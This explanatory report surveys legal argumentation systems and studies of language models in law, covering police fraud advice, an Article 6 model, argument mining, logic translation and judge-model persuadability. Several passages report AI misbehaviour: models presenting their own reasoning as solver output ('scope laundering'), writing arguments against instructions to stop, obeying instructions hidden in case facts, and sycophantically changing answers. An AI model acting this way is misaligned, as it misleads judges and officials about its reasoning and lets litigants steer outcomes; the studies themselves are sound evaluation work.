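Although the tool uses arguments to reach its advice, it then gives the buyer a single recommendation. The developers worked out the smallest sets of answers that lead to advice against reporting and wrote an explanation for each set by hand. One explanation might be that the case is probably not fraud because the buyer used a trusted web shop.

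Buyers can always file a report, whatever the tool advises, and the police process every report, according to the Algorithm Register's *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*. This Dutch government page, last changed in November 2025, listed the tool as still in use.

By the time of Odekerken's thesis, people had used the tool more than 300,000 times. Users rated it 4.3 out of 5 on average in a poll shown right after the session. Analysts, who typically decide without relying on the tool's advice, agreed with that advice on about 85% of submitted reports. Odekerken attributes some of the disagreement to information that reached the police later, such as an investigation of the same web shop.

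The 85% agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds, because on the figures from the launch, a program that called every report a criminal offence would have agreed with the police about 76% of the time. The comparison is rough, since the tool chooses between more than two outcomes and has probably changed which reports people submit. A bigger problem is that the rate covers only people who went on to report. If the tool wrongly persuades a victim not to report, there is no report for an analyst to check. A government letter to the Dutch parliament, published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, gives the tool as an example of police AI without significant consequences for citizens. That may be true of most users, but the agreement rate can't establish that it is true of victims who followed bad advice.

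According to Prakken, one reason the police tool succeeded where more ambitious systems struggled is that it only has to assess whether the citizen's story, if true, may amount to fraud. The police investigate later whether the story is true. A judge has to settle both questions, and the second often requires a great deal of everyday knowledge that nobody has managed to write down as rules.

A second police system, which classifies suspicious web shops, comes closer to an argument assistant for experts. It uses rules to determine which factors are present, then compares the shop with earlier ones to suggest whether it is fraudulent. If the system finds a quality mark on a site that the organisation behind the mark has not registered, it concludes that the mark is fake. An analyst who sees that the image is not a quality mark at all can enter this, and the argument no longer holds. The system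 also lists missing facts that could change its advice, such as whether a test payment would go to a foreign bank account.

### The Article 6 tool

A group at the University of Liverpool modelled a much larger piece of law, Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial. Like the Strasbourg predictors, the group's program assesses whether a state violated the Convention, but it derives the answer from legal rules.

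Collenette and colleagues built their system as an abstract dialectical framework, which generalises Dung's framework. Each statement has its own acceptance condition, a formula that determines its status from the statements directly below it, whereas every argument in a Dung framework has the same condition, that none of its attackers is accepted. An abstract dialectical framework can also contain statements that support others, and conditions such as "both of these" or "this one unless that one".

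The verdict is at the top of the hierarchy, with five issues below it. The issues break down into factors and finally into 35 questions for the user.

| Issue | Some of the questions |
|---|---|
| Victim status | Is the applicant a victim? |
| Admissibility | Is the case well founded? Has the applicant exhausted the national courts? |
| Fair and public hearing | Did the case take a reasonable time? Did the two sides have equal opportunities? |
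| Presumption of innocence | Did the prosecution bear the burden of proof? Did the applicant get the benefit of any doubt? |
| Minimum rights | Did the applicant know the charge? Did the applicant have access to a lawyer and an interpreter? |

The user answers all the questions, and the program works upwards from the answers. It prints a sentence for each statement, such as "The case was conducted in a reasonable time", and ends with the verdict. If the answers satisfy all five issues, it finds no violation.

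The acceptance condition for publicity shows what these formulas look like. Let N mean that nothing in the case called for privacy (the model asks four questions about this), H that the hearing was public, and P that the court pronounced its judgment publicly. The published condition is equivalent to

(N and H and P) or (not N and not H and not P)

The proceedings therefore pass if they were entirely public and had no reason to be private, or if they had such a reason and were entirely private. But Article 6 lets a court exclude the public from a trial, for instance to protect a child, while still requiring it to pronounce judgment publicly. A court that did this would fail the published condition, and the program would report a violation if it uses that condition. The published formula may be a misprint of the one in the program. In any case, a lawyer can spot the problem by reading a single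 line, whereas nobody could check the word counts of the Strasbourg predictors this way.

### What the 97% means

The results date from 2023. In the first of three evaluations, Collenette and colleagues ran the program on 40 decided cases and report that it matched the court's decision in 39 of them (97%). Ten of the cases had been used to test an earlier version. The other 30 were new, half with a violation and half without, and the program got 29 right. One case, *Khanustaranov v. Russia*, appears in both groups, so the program matched the decision in 38 of 39 different cases, which hardly changes the percentage.

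They compare this with the 84% that Aletras and colleagues' program achieved on 80 Article 6 cases. But that program worked from text, whereas the researchers gave the Liverpool program answers to legal questions, and took those answers from the final judgments.

Suppose a judgment states that the national proceedings took unreasonably long. Someone who has read it answers "no" to the question about reasonable time, and the program reports a violation. This matches the court's decision, but the court had already done the difficult part, which was deciding whether the length was reasonable. When a judgment contains no adverse finding, the program returns its default outcome, "no violation". This helps to explain why it got all 15 of the new cases without a violation right.

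The one error, in *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, supports this reading. The researchers wrongly answered the question about unreasonable delays by the government, and that single answer reversed the verdict. Collenette and colleagues rightly use the case to show how easily a user can trace a mistake in their model, but it also shows that the program's reliability depends on each answer. They acknowledge that the model gives no guidance on how to answer the questions.

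They also argue that answering the questions takes no more expertise than drafting the statement of facts that a predictor needs. A sceptical judge might only half accept this, because a statement of facts can report that a trial lasted six years without deciding whether six years was reasonable. The 97% shows that the model usually draws the right conclusion from the court's own findings, which is useful to know because a model with badly wrong rules would fail even this test. To find out how well the tool works before a judgment exists, researchers would have to give lawyers only the two sides' submissions and measure how often two lawyers give the same answers.

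The other two evaluations concerned a separate tool, which advises whether the court will consider an application. This matters in practice because the court declares about 90% of applications inadmissible. In a pilot, three lawyers who work with the Convention tried the tool and filled in a questionnaire. All three found it useful and expected it to save time, but one thought it captured only some aspects of how she or he decides admissibility. In a wider survey of 14 lawyers, almost all found the tool useful, and most thought its explanations justified its advice. One asked for references to the most important cases, which the explanations lacked.

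These surveys are small and record opinions. Neither compared the tool's advice with the court's decisions on admissibility. The 97% figure is for a different program from the one the lawyers approved of.

The group has since extended the admissibility tool. *Tackling the Backlog*, by Atkinson, Bareham and colleagues, describes a website that helps applicants complete the court's form and then recommends whether to submit it. The model behind it has 87 statements and up to 74 yes-or-no questions, and the site skips any questions that earlier answers have made irrelevant. If it advises against applying because the applicant has already received redress, it shows that reason but cannot explain why the redress was enough, because the applicant supplied that answer. Atkinson and colleagues plan to add software that reads the facts of a case and connects them to the questions.

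### Encoding the law by hand

In both systems, people have to write the rules and keep them up to date, which is also the main weakness of factor lists. The police tool took several years to develop, although it covers only one type of offence. Odekerken reports that the rules for fraud were fairly easy to identify, but that the counterarguments caused trouble because police experts without a background in logic found it hard to foresee how an attack on one argument would affect the others. The developers built a display that showed the effect of adding or removing a fact, and asked the experts to judge sample cases.

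Changing the rules proved difficult when the police decided to also accept reports of attempted fraud, where the buyer noticed the deception in time and did not pay. Under the existing policy, a fraud victim was supposed to wait at least five days after the promised delivery date before reporting. The experts found it hard to say whether this also applied to someone who had never paid and was expecting no delivery. A human official could have left the question until such a case came up, but the developers had to decide where in the system the counterargument belonged.

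The Liverpool model makes some changes easier, because each acceptance condition depends only on the statements directly below it. A new precedent may require a change to only one condition. Collenette and colleagues also saved work by building the model from the court's own guides to Article 6 instead of analysing large numbers of past cases. But somebody still has to notice when the law changes. One of their published admissibility questions is whether the applicant applied within six months of the final national decision. For decisions taken since February 2022, the limit has been four months. Someone who applies in the fifth month could therefore pass the tool's check but miss the court's deadline.

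Language models may reduce the work of writing and revising rules, though someone would have to check the output. Odekerken expects police experts to struggle to extend the rules themselves, and suggests giving them a tool that shows the consequences of each change. Such a tool would help with changes the experts already know about, but an outdated rule is harder to notice because the program produces the same orderly explanation from it as from a current one.

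## Language models that extract and write the arguments

CATO's developers prepared 148 cases by hand, and the Dutch police took several years to encode a single type of offence. Language models can now attempt most of this work. They can find the arguments in a judgment, translate statutes and facts into formal rules, and write new arguments and counterarguments, but they do some of these tasks much better than others.

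### Finding the arguments in a judgment

Legal argument mining is the automatic extraction of arguments from legal texts. *Legal Argument Mining*, by Liepiņa, Galloni and colleagues, surveys 21 papers on it and describes the usual stages. A program picks out the sentences that contain part of an argument, marks where each part begins and ends, and labels it, for instance as a premise or a conclusion. It then predicts which parts support or attack which others. Researchers score the output against labels people gave the same text. These labels are scarce because legal experts are expensive. A sentence also may not have a single correct label, since the conclusion of one argument is often a premise of the next.

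Giacchetta, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Analysis of Legal Rulings*, tested GPT-4o on ten civil and ten criminal rulings of the Italian Court of Cassation. The model split each ruling into paragraphs, grouped those on the same theme, and labelled each group with one of six kinds of legal argument, or "None" if none fitted. A textual argument, for example, relies on the wording of a law, a doctrinal one on precedent, and a prudential one on practical consequences. A professor of constitutional law labelled all the rulings, and four junior annotators each labelled some of them. Labelling a ruling took a person between 30 minutes and two hours.

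The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

| Annotators compared | Criminal rulings | Civil rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Professor and juniors | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Professor and GPT-4o | 0.15 | −0.03 |
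| Juniors and GPT-4o | 0.07 | −0.09 |

On the civil rulings, GPT-4o's answers matched people's no more than chance would predict. But the professor and the juniors hardly agreed with each other, so it is hard to say what the model should have answered. Giacchetta and colleagues partly blame the six categories, which suit Italian rulings poorly because the American scholar Philip Bobbitt devised them for US constitutional law.

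Counting GPT-4o as right if it matched either human raised κ on the criminal rulings to 0.46, but this still overstates the model's performance. Of the 254 criminal paragraphs in this comparison, 212 had the label "None", so a program that always answered "None" would have been right about 83% of the time. By the published figures, GPT-4o was right about 82% of the time, and it found none of the eight textual arguments.

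Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026), in *LAMUS*, tested models on the easier task of labelling each sentence of an American court opinion as fact, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion or other. On Texas criminal cases, a small Llama 3 model reached 65% accuracy from instructions alone and 76% when it had to justify each label. Adding labelled examples to the prompt lowered its accuracy to 46%, but training it on 2,585 labelled sentences raised it to 85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.4% with every type of prompt, far below the 17% expected from random guessing among six labels. The most likely reason is that the researchers' software could not read the model's answers.

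The human labels were unreliable here too. GPT-4 flagged 1,058 of 4,042 labels as doubtful, and reviewers confirmed that 273 of these (6.8% of the total) were wrong. The published estimate is higher, at 785 wrong labels (19.4%), supposedly because it includes errors from spot checks. However, 785 is also the number of flagged labels that the reviewers found correct, so the two groups may have been mixed up.

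Neither study tested whether a model can tell which argument attacks which, an ability an argument assistant needs. A sentence labelled "analysis" may support the agency's reading of the law or undermine it, and Dung's procedure needs the attacks as input. A few collections record such relations. Liepiņa and colleagues describe a collection of 40 judgments by the EU's Court of Justice on state aid, with labels for support, rebuttal and undercutting.

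### Translating tax law into logic

If a language model can translate legal text into formal rules and facts, a conventional program can do the reasoning. Researchers can then run the translation and check whether it gives the right answer.

*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using 12 models to answer questions about tax law. In one, the model read the statutes and the facts and answered directly. In the other, it translated the facts and the question into Prolog, a logic programming language, and a Prolog program worked out the answer from rules that people had written. For example, if the question is how much tax Alice owes for 2015, the program calculates the amount. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

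| Model | Exact tax, direct | Exact tax, via Prolog | Yes or no, direct | Yes or no, via Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 82 | 83 | 82 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 88 | 90 | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81 | 88 | 95 | 87 |

All 12 models calculated more amounts correctly by translating, and all 12 did better on the yes-or-no questions by answering directly.

The direct answers may rely partly on memory, because the test questions have been public since 2020. When asked to pick out the original wording of a question from among paraphrases, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% after a correction for chance. Kordjamshidi and colleagues therefore changed the numbers in the statutes and cases. On yes-or-no questions involving arithmetic, GPT-5's direct accuracy fell from 98% to 73%, while its accuracy as a translator stayed at 95%. Memory probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The false statements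 in the new questions gave amounts within about 5% of the correct one, which makes them hard to reject, and GPT-5's accuracy fell only six points when it had to calculate the exact tax.

In this experiment, people had already translated the statutes. Kordjamshidi and colleagues also reproduce results from an earlier study by Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, in which models had to write the rules as well. GPT-5 calculated 53% of the amounts correctly and 13% incorrectly, and the system declined to answer the rest because the code failed a check. With rules written by people, it got 50% right and 2% wrong. Answering directly, GPT-5 got 76% right and 24% wrong. A tax office might well prefer a system that gives fewer right answers but also fewer wrong ones, since an official can handle the unanswered questions, while a wrong answer could send a taxpayer the wrong bill.

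### What contracts leave unsaid

Tax statutes are full of amounts and thresholds. Contracts leave more to the reader's understanding, and a translator has to decide how much of that to write down. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, tested five models on clauses from real confidentiality agreements. Each question paired a clause P with a statement H:

- H follows from P if "P and not H" is impossible.
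- H contradicts P if "P and H" is impossible.
- Otherwise the clause leaves H open.

The model translated both into logic, and a program called Z3 checked which of the three applied.

This standard is stricter than a lawyer's. One clause lets the recipient use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". A lawyer might conclude that the recipient may not use it for any purpose the agreement doesn't state. That conclusion follows logically only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. When Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 pairs by the strict standard, 89 labels changed from a definite answer to "open".

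Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the best translations. Z3 gave the correct answer for 74.5% of the pairs when it ran on Claude's translations, but for only 42% with Llama 3.1 8B's, which is below the 48% from always choosing the most common answer. Some translations contained assumptions with no basis in the text. For instance, a model turned a clause about returning materials on request into obligations that outlast the contract. Other translations did not run. After three rounds of repairs, 29% of Llama's translations were still unusable, but none of Claude's were.

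The researchers also had each model work through the logic itself and report the result as if the solver had produced it. Claude's accuracy rose to 83%, but the models often reported a definite answer where Z3 itself found the question open. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering" and found it in 15% of cases for the best model and 52.5% for the worst (29% without the unusable translations). It could easily mislead an expert, who would see an answer beside several lines of logic and assume the answer came from the logic. An assistant can avoid this by running the solver and displaying only its result.

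For the open cases, Wang and colleagues suggest that the solver could find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle the question, and the lawyer could then accept or reject them. In the example, she would only have to check whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, instead of reading the whole translation.

### Two groups write rules for fraud

Checking someone else's rules is easier than writing them from scratch, so a language model might help even if its first attempt is poor. In *Creating an argumentation-based system for fraud detection in law enforcement*, Scheffers observed five researchers in AI and law as they tried to build a small version of the Dutch police's fraud tool. Three worked without a language model, while the other two could use one and chose ChatGPT. Each group received the Dutch legal article on fraud and forum posts about nine kinds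 of online fraud. They had 75 minutes, which Scheffers deliberately made too short to finish the task. They typed IF-THEN rules into a program that turned them into ASPIC+ arguments, and they could rank the rules to resolve conflicts.

The pair first asked ChatGPT to turn the article into rules, but the results were too general to apply to the forum posts. They then gave it example cases and asked for reasons for and against fraud, but the resulting rules fitted little beyond those examples. They finally went back to the article and worked out the rules themselves. One remarked that "by doing this incorrectly really quickly, you learn a lot", and both still thought that ChatGPT had helped them get started.

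The pair's published rules all lead towards a finding of fraud, with no counterarguments or priorities, so an argument assistant built on them could never present the seller's side. The pair also treated a false name as one way of making a benefit unlawful, although the article lists deception and unlawful benefit as separate requirements. Under these rules, someone who used a false name to collect money he was owed might count as a fraudster.

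The group without ChatGPT kept the two requirements apart, wrote rules for both sides and ranked them, but they also made a mistake. Under one of their rules, if the buyer received something, the seller did not intend an unlawful benefit, and this defeats every argument for fraud. A buyer who paid for a phone and got a worthless copy would presumably answer that he had received something, and the system would then conclude there was no fraud.

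The study had only five participants, none of them an expert in fraud law, so the differences may come from the people rather than from ChatGPT. Scheffers suggests using language models to comment on rules that people have written, for example by pointing out inconsistencies. This seems promising, because if the pair had asked a model how a seller's lawyer would attack each rule, it might have given them the counterarguments they lacked.

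### Writing the three-step argument

Language models write legal arguments fluently, so the tests concentrate on whether the arguments have a basis in the cases. Zhang, Gray and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, had eight models write HYPO's three-step exchange. The input was a new trade secrets case and two precedents, each in the form of a list of factors. GPT-4.1 then listed the factors that the argument attributed to each case, and a program compared them with the originals:

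accuracy = 1 − (invented factors / factors in the three cases)

use of factors = correctly cited factors / factors in the three cases

The models scored over 90% for accuracy when a valid argument existed, though they often left out relevant factors. Each case had about 12 factors, so the three cases had about 36, and a score of 90% would still mean three or four invented factors in every exchange. The formulas also don't measure the quality of an argument, so a model that attributed every factor to the right case could score perfectly even if its conclusion was foolish.

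In 30 of the 90 tests, no valid argument existed. In one example, the plaintiff in the new case had taken security measures and the defendant had used invasive techniques to get the secret. One precedent involved disclosures in negotiations and in a public forum, and the other involved information that people could work out or obtain elsewhere. The new case had no factor in common with either precedent. The models had instructions to stop in such tests, but most of them wrote an argument anyway.

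An argument assistant has a serious fault if its model writes arguments for both sides even when only one has a case. An official who sees three paragraphs for the applicant and three for the agency will reasonably assume that the dispute is close.

In *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, Zhang and Ashley (2025) tried to fix this by having other language models, each with different instructions, review the draft. After the first model drafts one step of the exchange, a "factor analyst" compares the draft with the factor lists and reports anything invented. If the cases provide no basis for an argument, it must reply "TERMINATE", and the system produces none for that step. An "argument polisher" then looks for unused factors and improves the style. The first model may revise its draft once, and both reviewers then check it again.

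Zhang and Ashley tested this arrangement with two GPT-4o models and two Llama 4 models. They compared it with a single model, a single model with more careful instructions, and a pair of debating models without reviewers. The reviewers made the system better at declining to argue, reduced the number of invented factors and increased the use of real ones. The gain in declining is the most valuable, but it hardly requires a language model. When cases are lists of factors, a few lines of ordinary code can reliably check whether two lists overlap. Reviewing agents would be more useful for cases in ordinary prose, which this experiment did not include. An assistant for judges also probably doesn't need a polisher told to make arguments more persuasive.

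### Rehearsing an oral argument

A judge preparing for a hearing could put her questions to a model before she puts them to the lawyers. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, an article on the website Lawfare, Ho and Martin (2026) tried this with *TikTok v. Garland*, TikTok's challenge to a US law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. They repeated an experiment by the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky, who had given Claude Opus 4 the briefs and main precedents from one of his Supreme Court cases and had it answer the questions the justices had asked.

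At the TikTok hearing, the government was asked to distinguish *Lamont*, a precedent on Americans' right to receive speech from abroad. The model's first answer to this question included arguments that the government's lawyer developed only after Judge Sri Srinivasan pressed him. This is impressive, but the hearing took place in 2024 and the model may have seen the transcript in training. The tax experiment shows why such prior exposure matters.

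The model did worse on a question that misstated what the Supreme Court had decided in *Holder*, a case about deference to the government on national security. It accepted the false holding and argued from it, whereas a competent lawyer would have corrected the judge. A judge who has misremembered a precedent could therefore finish her rehearsal more confident in the mistake.

Ho and Martin also had a model read the briefs and precedents, then draft questions for the judges. When they showed one real and one generated question to people at a judicial conference, the audience disagreed about which was which. However, the model's questions gave each issue about as much space as the briefs did, whereas judges often use a hearing to ask about what the parties have avoided. Unlike the questions from a panel of judges, the model's questions also did not build on one another.

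So a judge might use the model to get the strongest answers to questions she already has, and perhaps to check that she hasn't overlooked an obvious question. She would still have to look for gaps in the briefs herself. Because the model may accept whatever a question assumes, she should first check that her questions describe the precedents correctly.

### How errors add up

An assistant that reads a file and displays the arguments has to do several tasks in a row. If it does five tasks and gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all five right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of essay preparation in which language models did well on the separate tasks but worse when one task fed into the next.

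*Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Legal Text*, by Vasileiadis, De Angelis and colleagues, tests a two-stage system on invented cases about liability for damage. A small language model extracted ten yes-or-no facts from each case description, such as whether the act caused the damage. A second program learned defeasible rules from these facts and the known outcomes, then used the rules to decide new cases. The paper scores both stages with F1, which falls with both false alarms and misses and equals 1 when there are neither.

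With the weakest extractor, the facts scored 0.66 and the outcomes 0.59. Further training of the extractor improved the fact scores by 23% and the outcome scores by 33%. Errors in the facts affect both stages of the system, because it learns its rules from faulty facts and then applies them to more faulty facts. The second program also added exceptions to fit the errors, which made the rules longer and harder to follow. An expert reading them might look for the legal reason behind an exception that exists only because a model extracted a fact incorrectly.

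Some mistakes are harmless because they affect an argument that would have lost anyway, but others change the outcome. In the example of the late application, the status of four arguments depended on the date in a hospital letter. If a model misread that date, the formal procedure would derive the wrong outcome even though every step was logically valid.

### What a link to the source can catch

The obvious safeguard is to let the expert check each argument against its source. Vasileiou and colleagues propose that every argument should point to the passage it came from. An official could click on the claim about the hospital stay and read the letter herself. This check catches a misread date, an invented factor or a quotation that isn't there, and it would expose many of the fabricated citations that have embarrassed lawyers in court.

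A link from a claim to its source passage works only if the expert reads the passage and checks whether it supports the claim. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, a 2026 paper on training models to stay within their sources, sorts answers into fully supported, partially supported, unsupported and contradicted. Its instructions warn that "topical overlap alone is not support". Support can be hard to judge. In the whiskey case from Alabama, the claim that security measures outweigh ease of copying would link to a passage about both, and only a careful reader would notice that the court had not ranked them.

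A link to a passage also doesn't show that the model relied on it. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) replaced the statute or precedent named in a case with an unrelated one, left the facts unchanged, and checked whether the model's verdict changed. They conclude that naming an authority is weak evidence that the verdict depends on that authority. This is a strong objection to a system that recommends a decision and cites a statute as its reason. It matters less for an argument assistant, because an expert can judge whether a passage supports an argument without knowing how the model produced the argument.

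Sadhu and colleagues also found that when they hid an instruction in the facts of a case, five models followed it between 73% and 96% of the time. This should worry anyone who builds either kind of system, because a litigant could do the same in a document he submits. The links would still lead to real passages, but the litigant would have influenced the choice of arguments.

Finally, links to sources do not show the reader passages that the model never found. Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5 whether a US agency had properly answered objections to its repeal of environmental regulations. In 18 minutes the model searched 88,800 public comments, read about 1,200 pages and wrote a memorandum with precise citations. Ho and Martin then examined its searches and found that it had retrieved only the top ten results for each query. The memorandum could easily have missed an objection that only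 one organisation had raised, and a judge who checked every citation would not have discovered this without also looking at the searches.

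## Whether a language model can weigh opposing arguments

In the dispute about the sick child, Dung's procedure left the narrow and the wide reading of "reasonable excuse" undecided, so the official had to choose between them. A language model will choose one if she asks it to, so an assistant could display the arguments on both sides and recommend a reading, which would spare her the hardest part of the work. Before relying on the recommendation, she would want to know whether the model's choice depends on the merits of the arguments or on something else, such as their style or order.

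### Letting models argue the case first

In *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law*, Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień (2026) tested whether a model chooses better after a proper debate, using GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models.

In their courtroom set-up, one copy of the model plays the plaintiff and argues that the answer to a question is "yes", and another plays the defendant and argues for "no". The plaintiff then replies, and a third copy acts as judge. This is HYPO's three-step exchange with a verdict added. In the "parrots" set-up, named after the description of language models as "stochastic parrots", a copy called Alex answers the question and then faces four critics. One questions the answer's assumptions, another tries to rebut it, another suggests different readings, and the last checks the logic. Alex can revise the answer over up to three rounds. The researchers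 also tried a simpler arrangement in which three copies answer separately, revise their answers twice after reading each other's, and then vote.

The test had 1,250 yes-or-no questions, 250 from each of five collections: law school exams, the Japanese bar exam, US tax law, privacy policies and a general logic test. The average scores of the three arrangements and of a model working alone were within 1.5 points of each other on a scale of 100. The debates also used more calls to the model, with four per question for the courtroom and nine for the vote.

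Although the averages are similar, each arrangement disagreed with the single model on roughly 7.5% to 10% of the questions. In these disagreements, the courtroom was right 47% of the time, the parrots 43% and the vote 52%. Each question had two possible answers, so the single model was right in the rest. When a debate changed the answer, it was about as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

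One question was whether an app's privacy policy, which mentioned "any information" about the position of the user's device, covered location data from WiFi. The single model answered "no" because the clause does not mention WiFi. The courtroom judge gave the expected answer, "yes", because the clause is broad enough to include it. The three voters also answered "yes", by two votes to one, but two of them justified their votes by discussing telephone numbers, which have nothing to do with the clause.

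Wrong "no" answers also made up a smaller share of the courtroom's errors, 66% compared with about 82% for the single model. Steging and colleagues suggest that the more polarised format may explain this. Another possible reason is that the plaintiff, who always argues for "yes", speaks twice and the defendant only once. An assistant that let the benefit applicant speak first and last might likewise tilt its recommendation towards the applicant.

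These results suggest that an assistant that shows both sides should use debate to inform the reader rather than to reach a better verdict. Steging and colleagues expect the fuller justifications to help people who work with such a system, though they did not test this on readers. The assistant could also answer each question with and without a debate and warn the official when the two answers differ, because the model is then close to guessing. The official could infer much less from matching answers, since both can be wrong.

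### How much the advocate matters

Persuadability is how much a decision depends on who argues the case and how well. A judge needs some of it, because a hearing is pointless if nothing the parties say can change her mind. But if she always sides with the better advocate, she is no longer deciding the case herself. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured where language models fall between these extremes.

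The researchers chose 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the US Courts of Appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. A dissent suggests that competent lawyers can disagree about the answer. Four models of different ability (GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1) acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words for the two sides. In each trial, a judge model received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, each written by a different advocate, and named the winner. They tested 20 judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

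The advocates were equally likely to appear on either side of a case. A judge model that paid no attention to the quality of the arguments should therefore side with each advocate about half the time. If two advocates meet in n trials and win m₁ and m₂ of them, the judge's pairwise persuadability is

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

For example, if GPT-5.1 beats GPT-4o in 75 of 100 trials, p₂ is 50/200, or 0.25. The score is 0 when the two advocates win equally often and 0.5 when one of them always wins. Population persuadability combines all six pairs of advocates, where N is the total number of trials:

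p_pop = Σ|m₁ − m₂| / 2N

Every judge model was persuadable to some extent. Population persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate in a pair won 58% to 70% of the time on average. When the strongest advocate met the weakest, it won 63% to 90% of the time. The 0.08 figure is a little too high, because with about 100 trials per pair, a judge model that ignored the arguments would still score about 0.04 by chance.

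The table shows six of the judge set-ups. The fourth column gives the share of trials in which swapping the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner. For the last two columns, the judge first decided without arguments and then received only an argument for the opposite outcome, either in a fresh prompt or in a conversation that included its earlier answer.

| Judge model | Population persuadability | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Winner changes with order | Changes answer, fresh prompt | Changes answer, conversation |
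|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.10 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.11 | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.11 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (chat) | 0.19 | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (reasoning) | 0.20 | 85% | 27% | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-5 nano (minimal reasoning) | 0.09 | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

(Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro during the study, so the last three figures in its row are for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A court that had relied on the older model could not have rerun it for an appeal.)

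GPT-5 nano has the lowest persuadability in the table, but it would make a poor judge. Swapping the order of the arguments changed its decision more than half the time, and a single one-sided argument usually changed its answer. It apparently scores low because it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one. Gemini 3.1 Pro also seldom gave way to a one-sided argument, but its answers were far more stable, which suggests they depended more on the facts and the law. A buyer who compared only the persuadability scores would miss this difference.

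Suttle and Lillis conclude that the order of the arguments has a significant effect on the models. The effect is clear for some models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose the party in second place in 59% of trials. For the best models the evidence is mixed, because their answers also vary when the input stays the same. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two identical runs could disagree up to 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08 ≈ 0.15). Its 11% disagreement rate may therefore be ordinary randomness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, which allows for at most 6% disagreement, so its 18% rate probably does reflect the order or the arguments themselves.

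In the two one-sided tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely changed its answer in a fresh prompt but did so in more than half of the conversations. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. A judge who tests her view by arguing with such a model may take its agreement as confirmation, even though it would have agreed with the opposite view too. Presenting both parties' arguments together largely avoids the problem because the user then expresses no position for the model to agree with.

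### Good law or good prose

A judge model should respond to good legal points rather than good writing, so Suttle and Lillis tried to separate the two. In one test, two copies of an advocate model argued against each other, and only one had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, although only one difference was statistically significant by itself. The summary helped GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, more than GPT-5.1. This suggests that GPT-4o had been missing legal points, and that the judge models gave some credit for them.

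Most judge models were also easier to persuade on American cases than on Irish ones. Suttle and Lillis take this as a further sign that legal content matters, because models have more knowledge of American law and should be better at recognising a good argument about it. With only five cases per country, though, the difference could easily be due to the particular cases chosen.

Two law graduates then read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and picked the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs (κ = 0.12). Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did. The judge models also consistently ranked GPT-4o least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it lowest. The models evidently responded to something the graduates missed or did not value.

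The models also differed in how often they chose the side that made more separate points. Gemini 3 Pro chose that side 43% to 45% of the time, depending on how much reasoning it did, while a small Qwen model chose it 59% of the time. A lawyer who knew which model the court used could adjust the number of points in her brief to suit it.

An argument assistant can avoid part of the problem by having one model write the arguments for both sides, which removes most of the gap in skill between the advocates. The parties' own submissions would still influence the result because the assistant has to work from them. Suttle and Lillis did not give the cases to human judges, so it is unclear how much worse the models are than people. Even before human judges, a leading barrister presumably wins more than half her cases against a mediocre one when the merits are equal.

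### Following the rule

Split decisions have no agreed answer, so they cannot show whether a model gets the law right. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) used an experiment with a roughly expected answer. In the original version, 31 US federal judges decided an appeal against a conviction for aiding war crimes. The experimenters varied whether the most relevant precedent supported the conviction. They also varied the defendant, who was either a remorseful Croat who had worked for reconciliation after the war or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal. The defendant's later conduct had no bearing on the legal question.

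GPT-4o mostly followed the precedent and disregarded the defendant's character, while the judges did the reverse. When the precedent supported the remorseful defendant's conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, but most of the judges overturned it. Law students in an earlier study had decided much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like the judges, for example by telling it to consider sympathy or to adopt legal realism, the view that judges do and sometimes should look beyond the formal rules. When told to be a realist, GPT-4o gave policy reasons but reached the same outcome. Most of the newer models they tested also decided more like the students than the judges, although the defendant's character affected a few models' decisions.

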